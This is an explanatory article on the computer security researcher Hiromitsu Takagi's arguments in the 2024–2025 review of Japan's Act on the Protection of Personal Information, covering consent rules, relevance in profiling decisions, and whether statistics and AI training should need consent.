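# Hiromitsu Takagi and the 2024–2025 triennial review of Japan's personal information law

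## What was under review, and what part did Hiromitsu Takagi play?

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) is Japan's general law on how companies and public bodies may handle information about people. Parliament passed it in 2003, and it took full effect in April 2005. Kuroda, Uehara and Sasaki (2025), lawyers who surveyed the reform, count two large revisions since then, one in 2015 and one over 2020 and 2021. The 2020 amendment requires the government to re-examine the law every three years. The review that began in November 2023 (here "the triennial review") led to an amending act that parliament passed on 10 July 2026, as the law firm Miyake reported in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026).

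Hiromitsu Takagi, a computer security researcher, was one of the experts who advised the Personal Information Protection Commission ("the Commission"), Japan's independent data protection authority, during that review. He argued in written opinions, in testimony and on his blog that the APPI requires people's consent where it should instead regulate the decisions organisations make about them.

### The law's purpose and its consent rules

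Article 1 of the APPI states the law's purpose. In the original text, *個人情報の保護に関する法律* (2003), this is to protect the rights and interests of individuals while having regard to the usefulness of personal information. The present wording keeps this aim and adds that the proper and effective use of personal information helps create new industries, a lively economy and a better life for the public. People who cite the article emphasize different parts of it. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital policy, quoted it in *個人情報保護法に関するビジネスの現場からの声* (2024) to justify asking experts and companies how to make data easier to use. Takagi starts from the closing words of the Japanese sentence, which name the individual's rights and interests, rather than the information, as what the law protects.

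"Personal information" means information about a living person that can identify them, either through a name, date of birth or other description, or through easy comparison with other information. Miyake's *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (2026) explains that the current definition also covers anything containing an individual identification code. A passport number is one such code. "Personal data" is a narrower term for personal information held in a searchable database. A name on a loose business card, for example, is personal information but becomes personal data when it is entered in a searchable customer list.

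The distinction is easy to miss because the law's title mentions only information. In *基礎から振り返る個人情報保護法の実務対応*, a lecture to fellow lawyers in Tokyo, Seko (2025) gave two relevant reasons why the APPI is hard to explain. The everyday sense of "personal information" differs from the legal one, and the definition of personal data includes the word "database", so nobody can follow the law without some grasp of how databases work.

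A company needs no consent for much of its ordinary handling of personal information, but it must specify what it will use the information for, keep to that purpose and keep the data secure. The Commission's secretary-general explained the reasoning to a Cabinet study group on data use on 21 January 2025, as recorded in the government's published minutes, *第２回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2025). When a company acquires data, it tells the person the purpose. The person then knows which data the company will use and why, can check on the company by demanding disclosure, and has in that sense accepted the arrangement. If the company wants to change the data, the purpose or the user, it normally needs the person's consent.

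A shop that collected addresses for deliveries, for example, needs consent before it uses them for something outside the purpose it announced. It also generally needs consent to hand personal data to another organisation (third-party provision). A company normally needs consent even to acquire sensitive personal information, such as a medical history or a criminal record. There are exceptions. For example, a company may pass data to a contractor that processes them on its behalf, and it may act without consent to protect someone's life or to improve public health where consent is hard to obtain.

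The law that remains is fairly permissive, with a few strict requirements. The secretary-general said that a private company on good terms with the people concerned can in principle do anything with their data, short of really malicious uses.

The law's consent requirements drew complaints. At the same meeting, the lawyer Atsushi Okada pointed out that the APPI requires consent for third-party provision and for acquiring sensitive personal information, however small the actual risk. Okada argued that the rule would often be unworkable if applied strictly, so lawyers and officials interpret it loosely, accepting implied consent, blanket consent and settings that are on by default. Companies also face no strict ban on making consent a condition of service. In Okada's account, the rule is therefore both too strict and too weak. Okada still wanted to keep some fixed categories, because a law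 has to draw lines somewhere.

Companies had been making a similar case. One view that the Digital Agency collected in April 2024 was that the law depended too heavily on consent and should also allow data to be provided to third parties on the grounds of contract performance, legitimate interests or the public interest. Another complaint was that a company may analyse records in-house after removing the names but may not pool them with other companies' records, even where more data would give better results. Takagi was therefore not alone in objecting to the consent rules in 2024, but his reasons were more unusual.

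### The Commission and the three-year clause

Until 2015 each minister supervised the companies in their ministry's industry. The 2015 amendment created the Commission and gave it supervision of the whole private sector, and the 2021 amendment added central and local government. The secretary-general told the study group that part of the push came from business. Japanese companies wanted personal data to flow freely from Europe, and for that the European Union had to recognise Japan's protection as adequate. The EU requires a supervisor independent of politics and the administration, and rules equivalent in substance to its own. The secretary-general warned that Japan would lose the recognition at once if it let its rules fall below the European level, so nobody in the review was free to redesign the consent rules from scratch.

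The legal basis for the review is Article 10 of the supplementary provisions of the 2020 amendment, which took full effect on 1 April 2022. Every three years the government must examine how the law is working, taking into account international trends, advances in information technology and the growth of new industries that use personal information. It must then take any measures it finds necessary, which need not include an amendment.

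The Commission started work in November 2023, heard from industry bodies and then individual experts, and published an interim summary on 27 June 2024. In *「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討」の今後の検討の進め方について* (2025), the Commission counted 2,448 comments on the summary from 1,731 respondents, all but 72 of them individuals. About three in five of the comments (1,486) dealt with generative AI, under the heading of data use without consent.

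### Takagi's work before the review

Takagi is a senior researcher at the Cyber Physical Security Research Center of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body. He also writes a long-running blog, 高木浩光@自宅の日記 (roughly, "Hiromitsu Takagi's diary at home"). Although his post is in computer security, the work he brought to the review was mostly legal history.

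The main product of that work is a series of articles, 「個人情報保護から個人データ保護へ」 ("From personal information protection to personal data protection"). Parts six to nine appeared in issues 12 to 16 of the journal 情報法制研究. For these parts, Takagi read foreign writing from the late 1960s onwards, much of which Japanese scholars had never cited. He also obtained internal papers from the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose 1980 privacy guidelines the Japanese government names as the model for the APPI. He concluded that Japanese legal scholarship had misread the purpose of such laws for some fifty years. He also published a companion article on South Korea with 玄政和, and found much the same confusion there.

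Takagi had been making parts of the argument well before 2023. His slides for the January 2025 meeting, *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消* (2025), list proposals from as early as 2016 on the reuse of medical data, including presentations to a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in February 2020 and to a government working group on regulatory reform in November 2022.

Takagi uses the list to answer a suspicion that he and his allies have gone over to the business side. He raises the question himself on the same slide, and asks what the Suica affair was about if they have not. That was an earlier dispute over travel-card records that the railway company JR East had passed to another firm. He answers that he never objected to turning such records into statistics. The problem, he says, was a practice, then spreading in medicine, of treating records as no longer personal once the names were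 removed, which put them beyond any legal control. This is his own defence, made years afterwards, but the proposals he dates show that he held his view on medical data long before the triennial review made it topical.

### What he submitted, and to whom

Four of his contributions went to official bodies. The blog posts in the table belong to the same campaign, though two of them deal mainly with European law.

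| Date | Forum | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | The Commission | Written opinion for its expert hearings |
| 21 November 2024 | The Commission's secretariat | Written answer to questions published in October |
| 21 January 2025 | Cabinet study group on data use | Testimony as guest speaker, with 54 slides |
| By 16 April 2025 | The Commission | Comments on its plan for the rest of the review |
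| 19 April 2025 | His blog | Post on the secondary use of data for statistics |
| 6 December 2025 | His blog | Post on the European Union's "Digital Omnibus" reform proposal |
| 11 February 2026 | His blog | Post on machine learning as statistical processing |

The Commission filed the first of these, Takagi's *個人情報保護法3年ごと見直し令和6年に対する意見* (2024), as a document for its meeting of 12 June, two weeks before the interim summary came out. Takagi later described it as pointing out that the current law over-regulates the use of data and generative AI.

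His January slides illustrate what he means by over-regulation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats consent as one of six possible grounds for handling data, along with others such as performance of a contract and legitimate interests. Takagi argues that Japan's private-sector rules are stricter than the GDPR because they require consent for providing data to a third party even when the recipient will use it for the original purpose, and because they restrict the acquisition of sensitive personal information more tightly.

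The second rule is difficult for developers of generative AI to follow, as Okada also noted in January. A developer that gathers text from public web pages will inevitably collect some medical histories and criminal records, and cannot ask everyone mentioned for consent. The Commission had tried to reconcile the statute with practice in a June 2023 notice on generative AI, but Okada thought the notice left much unsettled.

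On 16 October 2024 the Commission published a list of questions about the basic premises of the law. Takagi told the study group he took this as a sign that the Commission had at least partly understood his June opinion and had opened his questions for discussion. He may be right, but the Commission said only that some people had called for a return to fundamentals, without naming them. By October it also had the summer's 2,448 comments to consider.

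His answer of 21 November drew on about three years of research and was meant to supply the theory that the June opinion had lacked. It was part of a consultation in which the Commission's secretariat heard 11 experts and 17 organisations during November and December. The experts, whom it listed in *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2025), included constitutional scholars such as Joji Shishido and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto and the lawyer Ryoji Mori. The organisations included consumer groups, an association for AI governance and the trade body for online advertising.

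Takagi was in the minority at the hearings on at least one major question. The secretariat had named four kinds of risk to individuals. *「個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しの検討の充実に向けた視点」に関するヒアリングの概要について* (2024) reports that most of those the secretariat heard considered all four relevant and wanted a balanced response. Takagi treated one of them as central, the risk that organisations evaluate and sort people wrongly, and ranked the others below it or left them out.

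In January, Takagi testified before a study group of the Cabinet's Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Conference, which wanted to get more use out of data in fields such as medicine and finance. The group had no power over the Commission's proposals. In part of his testimony, he complained about the consultation. He told the group that the Commission had summed up the hearings by saying that opinions varied, and that it would struggle to decide anything from there. He said his position was directly opposed to that of Mori, who holds that a person's involvement is an essential element of proper handling and more than a means to it. Takagi thought the review could not move forward until someone chose between the two positions, and he asked the scholars present to take his side. He had used Anthropic's Claude models to summarize his two opinions, and remarked that the AI explained them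 more clearly than he would.

By mid-April 2025, Takagi had submitted comments on the Commission's plan for the rest of the review. The Commission's digest, *「「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討」の今後の検討の進め方」に対して寄せられた意見の概要* (2025), lists him with seven other experts and 22 organisations. Seven of the eight experts, including Takagi, had also taken part in the autumn hearings, so the review drew on a small group of individual specialists.

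After that he argued mainly on the blog. In February 2026 he published *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR*, a criticism of France's data protection authority, the CNIL, in English, French and Japanese. Takagi drafted it with Claude after working out the points in conversation with ChatGPT, and published parts of the exchange underneath. These excerpts show that he considered the correction urgent because Japan was about to relax its consent rules for AI development, and he feared that the CNIL's narrower reading of European law could put the European Union's recognition of Japan at risk.

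## What does Takagi say the law should protect, and how would he regulate profiling?

Takagi's theory begins with the name of the APPI. He reads "protection of personal information" as the Japanese counterpart of the European legal term "data protection", although the phrase sounds as though the information itself needed protecting. The European term comes from the German *Datenschutz*, which took hold in the 1970s and means protecting people from the processing of data. German usage distinguishes it from *Datensicherheit*, which means keeping data secure. According to the minutes of the January 2025 study group meeting, Takagi said it would be better to describe such a law as one on the proper processing of data, with a rationale separate from the right to privacy.

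Takagi says that processing personal data harms people mainly through decisions, by which he means treating one person differently from others on the basis of data about them. A bank makes a decision about each applicant when it lends to one and refuses the next, but not when it counts its applicants by age group.

### Three layers of protected interests

In his January slides, Takagi places one interest at the core of the law, which is that organisations make appropriate evaluations and decisions about people when they do so by processing data. This requires every data item to be relevant to the decision's purpose, and as accurate, complete and up to date as that purpose requires. The formula and criteria behind the decision must also be sound. Completeness can require more data. For example, if a loan applicant's file records an old default but omits the later repayment, adding the repayment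 would benefit the applicant.

Takagi describes the rights to see one's data, have errors corrected and stop certain uses as instrumental. A person subject to a bad decision is often the first to suspect that something is wrong. That person can demand access to the data as evidence, then demand that an item be corrected if it is false, or stop being used if it is irrelevant to the decision.

Takagi treats several interests as secondary: confidentiality, freedom from unwanted solicitation, protection of private life, and the wish to know what is in one's own files, as when a patient asks a hospital for a medical chart. Rules that serve the core interest also partly protect these.

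The limits on purpose and on third-party provision are preventive rules. Data that suit one decision may be unsuitable for another, so the law stops a company from reusing them for a new purpose. It also restricts handing data to others, because nobody can be sure what the recipient will decide with them. Companies must keep data secure because the limit on handing them over would mean little if they leaked. Takagi concludes that nobody has a right against having their data passed on without consent, and that people who claim one have mistaken the means for the end. He would let an organisation share or reuse data without consent if the law secured the core interest in some other way, and his main example is statistics.

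The ranking also determines what the law covers. Takagi told the study group that a law built on confidentiality has no obvious limit, since almost any information might be something a person would rather keep private. If decisions are the law's core concern, it covers any information about identifiable people, however trivial or public, once someone organises it for systematic processing. It doesn't cover information that nobody organises this way, such as the face of a passer-by that a self-driving car's sensors happen to capture.

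### Why correlation is not enough

Takagi explains relevance with the example of a lender that infers a customer's preferred genre of music from the playback history on the customer's music player. The lender has statistics suggesting that fans of one genre are less likely to repay, and it sets the customer's credit limit accordingly.

Takagi says that music genre and playback history are irrelevant to creditworthiness, even if taste in music predicts repayment. On his reading, data protection law treats data as "relevant" only if it has what the UK's data protection regulator calls a "rational link" to the purpose, and a correlation does not establish one.

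His objection is about fairness. A correlation describes a group, and a customer who has never missed a payment would get a lower credit limit because other people with similar playlists defaulted. Takagi cites a 1973 American report warning against "statistical stereotyping", the assumption that each member of a group will behave as the statistics predict for the whole. He considers it discrimination to base a decision on irrelevant data. By discrimination he means an unreasonable distinction, whether or not anyone dislikes the people it disadvantages.

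Takagi argues that the law should cover even harmless-looking data because any item can be used unfairly if someone bases the wrong decision on it. He cites the German Constitutional Court, which held in its 1983 census judgment that no data item is trivial under automated processing.

The test is harder to apply than the example suggests. Income also predicts repayment only statistically, since some high earners default. Most people would accept its use because borrowers repay out of income. But an inventive lender could also describe a mechanism connecting repayment to an applicant's address, the number of recent job changes, or perhaps even listening to music at four in the morning.

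Takagi compares relevance to the "rational basis" test in American constitutional law, which requires a statute's distinctions between people to be rationally related to a legitimate purpose. The comparison does not help him much, because American courts apply the test leniently and often uphold statutes that rest on rough generalisations. A lender with solid statistics on loan defaults might well pass it. Takagi needs a stricter standard, but he did not spell one out in January.

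### The historical argument

Takagi's evidence that relevance was the original point comes mostly from the 1970s. The 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) is best known for its five principles of fair information practice. None of them mentions relevance, which Takagi thinks is why later readers missed the idea. He finds it further down, in one of eight safeguards, which requires an organisation to keep its data accurate, complete, timely and pertinent enough to ensure fairness in decisions about a person's rights, opportunities or benefits.

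The US Privacy Act of 1974 adopted "pertinence" as "relevancy", but only for the public sector. In 1977 a federal study commission proposed a body that could judge whether an item of information was irrelevant or unnecessary to a decision. The Reagan administration dropped the initiative that followed.

European writers had similar ideas. The English barrister Paul Sieghart wrote in 1976 that there is little risk to privacy if a system uses the right data for the right purposes and gives the right information to the right people. The Norwegian professor Jon Bing defined data protection in terms of people's interests when others use data about them to make decisions that may affect them.

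Under the second of the OECD's 1980 principles, personal data should be "relevant to the purposes for which they are to be used". The Japanese organisation JIPDEC translated this as a duty to use data within the scope of the stated purpose. This turned a test of whether a piece of data belongs in a decision into a limit on what a company may do with it, and Takagi calls it a mistranslation. According to his comparison of the main texts, the Japanese statutes of 1988 and 2003 have rules on accuracy but none on relevance.

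Takagi is right about the translation, but the old documents give less support to his ranking of interests. One of the five HEW principles is that people must be able to prevent their information from being reused for other purposes without their consent. Bing listed confidentiality and openness alongside good decisions, and the 1977 commission's three aims were less intrusion, more fairness and confidentiality. Takagi told the study group that the division into core and secondary interests was his own analysis. Even if the drafters had shared it fifty years ago, the Japanese parliament would still have to decide what the law should protect now.

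### His proposals on profiling

Profiling means using data to evaluate or predict something about a particular person. According to the Commission's digest of the autumn 2024 hearings, many speakers wanted some rule on it. Takagi says that writers on data protection already had profiling in mind in the late 1960s, and that Japan mainly needs to adopt the part of their solution that it left out.

Takagi would add a relevance requirement to the APPI and give people a right to stop an organisation from using irrelevant data to evaluate them or make decisions about them. The lender's customer, for example, could demand access, find the entry for musical taste and tell the lender to stop using it. The Commission could also intervene directly, even if the customer never suspected anything. Takagi argues that this kind of supervision, rather than policing leaks, was the original reason for having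 independent data protection authorities.

Takagi thinks direct intervention matters most in schools, because a child's consent means little and a child is unlikely to challenge a profile. He criticizes the education ministry for never asking whether schools will use a given set of data to evaluate pupils or make decisions about them, and if so, how to ensure that the decisions are appropriate. His model is the advance assessment that public bodies carry out for files linked to My Number, the national identity number. He would add checks on whether a school intends to use the data to make decisions and whether the data are suitable for those decisions.

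All this depends on someone being able to judge relevance. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer who had criticised the consent rules at the same meeting, warned that substantive standards also have problems. Broad wording leaves companies unsure what the law forbids, which can deter harmless uses, and makes the rule hard for the authority to enforce. Okada was referring to the APPI's existing ban on inappropriate use, but a statutory relevance test would have the same problems.

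Takagi gave a partial answer when the constitutional scholar Joji Shishido asked how organisations would put his ideas into practice. Private companies may currently treat all their databases as one and publish a long list of purposes for the whole, while public bodies must define each file by the particular task it serves. Takagi would offer companies the public-sector method as an option. Companies that chose it could share data more freely, and the rest would stay under the present strict limits on third-party provision. Such narrow purposes would at least give a regulator something to judge relevance against. The Commission's guidance for ministries that design policies around personal data already lists relevance among its principles, so it has some experience to draw on, though ruling on a bank's credit formula would be much harder than advising a ministry.

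Clearer purposes would also leave a gap, because data can be highly relevant to a harmful purpose. If a gambling site wants to find customers who will keep betting, a record of heavy losses is highly relevant. The constitutional test that Takagi borrows requires a legitimate purpose, but his January proposals deal only with the data. Some speakers at the hearings wanted an outright ban on uses that exploit psychological weakness, which would address the gambling site more directly.

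### Can an inference do harm by itself?

Takagi would regulate decisions based on profiling rather than the inferences themselves. One of his slides contrasts this with the view of Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, another constitutional scholar in the review, who, as Takagi describes it, sees the problem as inferring or generating information about people. Takagi compares the power of computer processing to that of a legislature, which also sorts people by general rules. On this reasoning, keeping a guess about someone's health on file does not wrong them, but charging them more for insurance because of it does.

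Yamamoto starts from a different idea of privacy in *日本における情報プライバシー権と個人データ保護*, a set of conference slides. People once got privacy by going into a room and shutting the door, but now someone who watches a video alone at home shares that fact with the streaming company. Privacy therefore means choosing whom to share data with, and the recipient being set up so that the data go no further. On this view, inference would matter because it can take that choice away. A viewer may be content for the company to know which videos they watch but not that they are ill, and the company might deduce the illness from the videos.

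Takagi would still regulate such a file. He would apply the law to identifiable data even when the holder plans no decision, because the holder or someone else might later make one, and the holder would still have to keep the data secure. But if the deduction leaked to the viewer's family, the harm would come from their knowing it, and no organisation would have made a decision. Takagi can count that only as damage to a secondary interest, though the viewer would probably consider that interest the main one.

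His focus on decisions still has practical advantages. Companies constantly draw trivial inferences, such as a customer's likely shoe size, and requiring consent for inferences in general would produce more of the requests that people already click through. Takagi is more persuasive on lending or school selection, where the harm comes from how an organisation treats someone. Inferences about illness or sexuality seem to need their own rule, and some speakers at the hearings proposed banning profiling that outputs sensitive personal information.

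### The four risks and the dispute over self-control

Takagi's three layers give him a ranking of the four risks in the Commission's October 2024 paper.

| Risk | What the Commission described | Takagi's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | An organisation evaluates and sorts people by processing their data, then acts on the result in a way that affects them | Core |
| B | An organisation uses data to reach a particular person, for example with sales approaches | Secondary |
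| C | Others learn what a person wants to keep private | Secondary |
| D | A person cannot control their own data as they freely choose | Outside the law's scope |

By excluding D, he rejects informational self-control theory, the view that people have a right to control information about themselves. He told the study group that it was time to give the theory up. The government has said since the 1988 law that it does not adopt the theory, and he argues that neither the OECD guidelines nor EU law rests on it. He still suspects that it lies behind Japan's consent rule for providing data to third parties, but he also suggests that the rule may exist because companies state their purposes too loosely for the law to bind a recipient to them.

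Mori, a lawyer, disagrees with Takagi most directly. In the passages Takagi quotes, Mori bases the case for people's involvement on Article 3 of the APPI, which calls for careful handling of personal information out of respect for the individual as a person. Takagi replies that "involvement" covers both access, correction and cessation, which he accepts as established rights, and consent, which he denies is one. He also wants the Commission to supervise companies, because individuals' ability to do so is limited. According to Takagi, Mori answers that the limits of involvement are no reason to do without it. Their positions are closer than Takagi's talk of direct opposition suggests, since Takagi would keep much of this involvement and even add a new right.

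MyDataJapan, a group of IT engineers, wants people to understand the risks in advance and control their data as they see fit. Takagi calls this the logic of the strong. He says only experts can judge the risk, however much companies disclose. The Commission found general agreement at the hearings with his premise that individuals have limited understanding and little bargaining power. But Takagi concedes that companies must disclose enough for people to find improper processing, and the group complained that companies do not disclose that much.

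When the secretariat asked one consumer group what harm it had in mind, the group said that people have no real choice when they must agree to a service's terms to use it. Takagi thinks consumer groups should instead demand protection from decisions based on irrelevant data. He adds that requests for consent make people uneasy, because they wonder whether the button is a trap and whether pressing it makes them responsible. That may well be true, but it does not answer the group's complaint, because a customer who must accept a company's terms to get an essential service has lost a choice even if every later decision about them is fair.

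The fullest defence of self-control appears in the Commission's April 2025 digest of comments. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations was among the commenters, but the digest does not attribute individual passages. One passage asks for an explicit statement that self-control is the centre of the "rights and interests" in Article 1. It also accepts that strict consent rules can block necessary uses, and proposes a general clause, modelled on the GDPR, for weighing the need for the data against the harm to the person's control. Another comment welcomes the fact that risk D remains and argues that any relaxation of consent should still rest on a right of self-determination. Like Takagi, these commenters would let some data move without consent, but they would require a company to justify overriding a person's control even where it makes no decision about that person.

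Shishido doubted that the theory and the APPI had much to do with each other. Shishido said that if the APPI were an attempt to put informational self-control into law, it would be a piece of junk, with at most a trace of the idea in the right of access. The theory applies mainly to relations with the state, where it bears on whether a government may collect or create information about people at all. This counts against both the comment that puts self-control at the centre of the APPI and Takagi's suspicion that the theory shaped the consent rule. Shishido still advised the meeting not to declare the theory dead, arguing that its ideal of personal control is part of the reason people now expect the government to step in where individuals cannot manage their data themselves.

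## Why does he hold that statistics and AI training need no consent?

If bad decisions are the main harm that data can do to people, as Takagi believes, data that nobody uses for decisions about them should need much less regulation. He applies this to statistics in his January 2025 slides. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law exists mainly to ensure that organisations make appropriate decisions about people when they process data.
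2. It limits reuse and third-party provision because a new user might base an unsuitable decision on the data.
3. Producing a statistic involves no decision about anyone in the data.
4. The law can guarantee that whoever receives data for statistics will not use them to make decisions about those people.
5. Given that guarantee, consent to third-party provision protects nothing essential, and the law should not require it.

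Most of the dispute is about whether decisions really are the main concern, and whether the law can give such a guarantee.

Takagi would still regulate the data. Whoever held them would have to keep them secure, and the law would need rules to stop anyone using them for decisions. He would therefore keep records under the law even if codes replaced the names, because a holder could still single out the person behind a code.

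Takagi would also drop several other duties. Producing statistics would no longer count as using data outside their stated purpose. An organisation producing statistics would not have to answer requests to see, correct or stop using the data, or meet the law's standards of data quality, which he regards as the statistician's problem. An error in one person's record may make the statistic less accurate, but it does not lead anyone to treat that person badly. The error could still harm other people who rely on the statistic, and Takagi would address that harm when someone uses the statistic to make a decision.

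### A drug's side effects

His main application is medical research, and a hypothetical drug study shows where he draws the line. Suppose twenty hospitals send a research centre the records of 40,000 patients who took a drug. Each record gives the patient's age, dose and kidney function, and any liver damage that followed. The centre finds liver damage in 200 patients, or 0.5%, but in 4% of those over 75 with weak kidneys. It publishes both figures. So far nobody has treated any of the 40,000 patients differently because of their data.

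Later, a doctor sees a 78-year-old with weak kidneys, looks up the 4% figure and prescribes something else. This is a decision about a named patient. The doctor needs the published rate and the patient's own age and test results, which have to be accurate and relevant. Takagi calls this step primary use and does not want to forbid it. His ban would apply to the 40,000 records. An insurer, for example, could not use one of them to raise the premium of the patient it describes.

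A strict ban would also stop the centre from warning a patient whose record showed an overlooked danger, because a warning treats that patient differently from the rest. The ban would need an exception for such cases.

Current law makes even the first step difficult. According to the minutes of the January meeting, Iwamura, a managing director of the business federation Keidanren, said that pseudonymised records must normally stay inside the company, so a drug maker cannot pass them to the authorities when it applies for approval. Companies had also told Keidanren that the exception for public health was almost impossible to use.

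In medicine, though, consent may also protect the trust between doctors and patients. One commenter in the Commission's April 2025 digest warned that sending named medical records to companies without consent could damage that trust. Patients who expect their records to be shared may tell their doctors less. Takagi ranks confidentiality as a secondary interest, but losing it here would also leave doctors making decisions with incomplete data, which is a harm by his own standard.

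Another commenter doubted the guarantee, arguing that if anyone can receive data for statistics, some recipients will take it with no intention of obeying the rules. The commenter wanted outside certification of recipients' controls. This doesn't refute Takagi, whose whole argument depends on a legal guarantee, but it means a prohibition alone might not be enough.

### Mori's objection

Companies may already turn data they hold into statistics without consent. Ryoji Mori, the lawyer who defends people's involvement in how others handle their data, objects to extending this to cases with an extra step before aggregation. Takagi quotes him as giving three such cases: acquiring data in order to make statistics, generating information by profiling and then aggregating it, and passing data to another organisation for aggregation. Mori says the extra step, "needless to say", needs its own assessment,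 and that the person concerned must be involved in all three cases.

Takagi replies that Mori says "needless to say" because there is no reason to give. He sees no risk in aggregating profiled information, because he thinks the harm comes from decisions, not from generating information. He agrees that when data change hands, the law must stop them circulating further and bind the recipient to the stated purpose, but he denies that this requires consent. He told the study group that Mori's rule would block the reuse of medical data that the group was discussing.

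His reply is convincing on sharing, because a binding rule on the recipient probably protects people better than a consent box they tick without reading. But his claim of "no risk" is too strong for profiling. A supermarket that wanted to publish the share of its customers who are pregnant might first have to infer which ones are. The published figure would harm nobody, but the supermarket would hold a list of probably pregnant customers, which could leak despite the security duty he invokes.

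The slides do not separately address newly acquired data. An app that starts recording people's movements purely to produce traffic statistics creates records that did not exist before, and one can reasonably ask whether the statistics justify creating them.

### Is training a model a form of statistics?

Takagi treats AI training like statistics because it turns personal data into parameters that describe general patterns. In his February 2026 post on the CNIL, the French data protection authority, he argues that the coefficients of a simple regression and the weights of a neural network differ only in complexity. On this view, training a model is like calculating the side-effect rate, and applying the model to someone is like the doctor's decision.

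Masahiro Sogabe, a constitutional scholar, questioned the comparison between AI training and statistics in 2023. Sogabe wrote that training can affect people indirectly because a trained model may be used to evaluate them, while statistics are not necessarily used that way. Takagi answers that people use ordinary statistics to evaluate individuals all the time. For example, a bank can compare an applicant's income with a published average. But the bank can't use the average to evaluate the applicant without knowing the applicant's income, and he thinks the law should regulate how the bank uses the applicant's income.

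He finds support in a 1997 recommendation on statistics from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation. Its explanatory memorandum separates general decisions, such as laws and vaccination campaigns, from individual ones, such as admissions and benefits. Organisations may use personal data collected for statistics only for general decisions. According to the memorandum, statistical processing does not in itself threaten people, and the danger is that someone will divert the data to other uses. The EU's 1995 data protection directive likewise required safeguards against using such data to support decisions about particular individuals. Takagi told the study group that British and French law had contained similar rules, and that the EU's plan for sharing health data put a ban on decisions first among its rules for secondary use.

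The current European text is less helpful to him. Under Recital 162 of the GDPR, neither the personal data nor "this result" should support decisions about a particular person. Read literally, this would stop a doctor from using the side-effect rate. Takagi concedes that this is the most natural reading, but he considers the words a drafting mistake. He found them in the negotiating text of 15 December 2015 but not in that of 20 November, and saw no sign that anyone had intended to change the older rule.

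Under the CNIL's guidance of April 2024, processing counts as statistical only if its aim is to produce aggregate figures for their own sake, and not to take later individual or collective decisions. The guidance therefore excludes the training of machine learning models. Takagi points out that the same test would implausibly exclude a census that a government uses to plan infrastructure.

A census still differs from a model that a lender trains solely to score loan applicants. Takagi would say that restricting the training achieves little, because the lender could train the same model on another legal ground and use it in the same way. He would rather check whether the data used for each score are relevant. That answer works better in Europe, where the GDPR requires data to be relevant, than in Japan, where the APPI does not. If Japan relaxed the rules on training without adding a relevance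 requirement, the protection he relies on would be missing.

### Web text and generative AI

In his January slides, Takagi also argues that the text and images a generative AI developer gathers from the web are not personal data, because nobody has organised them for the systematic processing of individuals. A crawler that saves a million pages will pick up many names, but it does not build a list with a row for each person. If he is right, the developer doesn't need an exception for statistics.

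The APPI partly supports him, since it defines personal data as personal information in a searchable database. But its restriction on acquiring sensitive personal information applies to information in any form, including a web page that mentions someone's illness. In *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, Masahiro Kurita of Nagoya University warns that complying with this restriction could make training prohibitively expensive. Takagi thinks the law should not cover such material even if obtaining consent cost little.

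He also claims that the GDPR is narrower than people think. It covers automated processing, and manual processing only where the data belong in a structured file. Takagi interprets "automated processing" using a 1974 computing standard, which defined data processing as the systematic performance of operations on data. He found that standard cited in an internal OECD draft from 1978. On his reading, writing a document on a word processor is not automated processing.

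The EU's Court of Justice took a much broader view in its 2003 Lindqvist judgment (C-101/01). Bodil Lindqvist, who worked for a Swedish parish, had put up web pages that gave her colleagues' names and some telephone numbers. She also mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The court held that this was processing by automatic means, because loading a page onto a server and making it accessible are at least partly automatic operations. It also treated the foot injury as health data. Lindqvist had not built a database of individuals, and the ruling did not depend on anyone deciding anything about her colleagues.

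The court was interpreting the 1995 directive, but the GDPR defines its scope in nearly the same words and counts collection and storage as processing. A crawler that downloads and stores pages about named people seems to fall well within that scope. Takagi may be right about what the drafters meant in the 1970s, but his reading does not match how the court applies EU law.

He later gave scope less weight. In *Digital Omnibus, Scope and Relevance* (2025), he wrote that the real question is which data an organisation may take into account for a given decision, not how much personal data the law can cover in the abstract. This seems a better position for him, because he can accept Lindqvist and still defend AI training as a form of statistics.

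That defence, however, fits generative models less well than it fits a side-effect rate. Nobody can recover a patient's chart from the figure 0.5%, but a language model may repeat facts about a real person from its training data. One commenter in the Commission's digest noted that removing all personal information from a model is said to be difficult, and feared that the exception would be of little use if any remaining trace disqualified a developer. Another worried that generative AI would disclose private matters, and asked for careful discussion of whether the APPI should address this.

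In the CNIL post, Takagi treats data breaches and re-identification as matters for separate safeguards. Those may be enough for an occasional leak. But a model that reliably answers questions about named people works partly as a reference file, and its answers about them are not aggregate results. If an employer rejects a job applicant because of the model's answer, Takagi's relevance rule would apply. It would not apply if a neighbour asked out of curiosity, because no decision is being made about the applicant, who may mind just as much.

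### Comparisons with Europe and Korea

Takagi uses the GDPR to show that consent is not the natural default. Its six legal bases are consent, contract, legitimate interests, legal obligation, vital interests and public task. For example, a European hotel can give a guest's name to a taxi firm when the guest has asked it to book a taxi, because the booking requires it. Japan's general rule requires consent here. Takagi says Japan cannot simply copy the contract and legitimate-interest grounds because its rules on stating purposes are loose.

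The GDPR is stricter in some ways than the comparison shows. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies in addition to one of the six bases, and the exception for statistics needs a basis in EU or national law. The GDPR also gives people a qualified right to object to statistical processing, although national law may limit it. One commenter in the digest wanted a right to object if Japan widened its exceptions, fearing that companies would otherwise interpret them too generously. Takagi's proposal would be looser than the GDPR here, since he would exempt statistics from requests to stop using data.

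South Korea has had a similar dispute. In 2020 it amended its law to allow organisations to process pseudonymised information without consent for statistics, scientific research and record-keeping in the public interest. The amendment still treated the data as personal information, but lifted the duties to answer requests for access, correction and deletion. Civic groups brought a constitutional complaint the same year. They argued that the change overturned a system built on consent and fixed purposes, and that the benefits of using people's data would not necessarily return to everyone. The Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in 2023.

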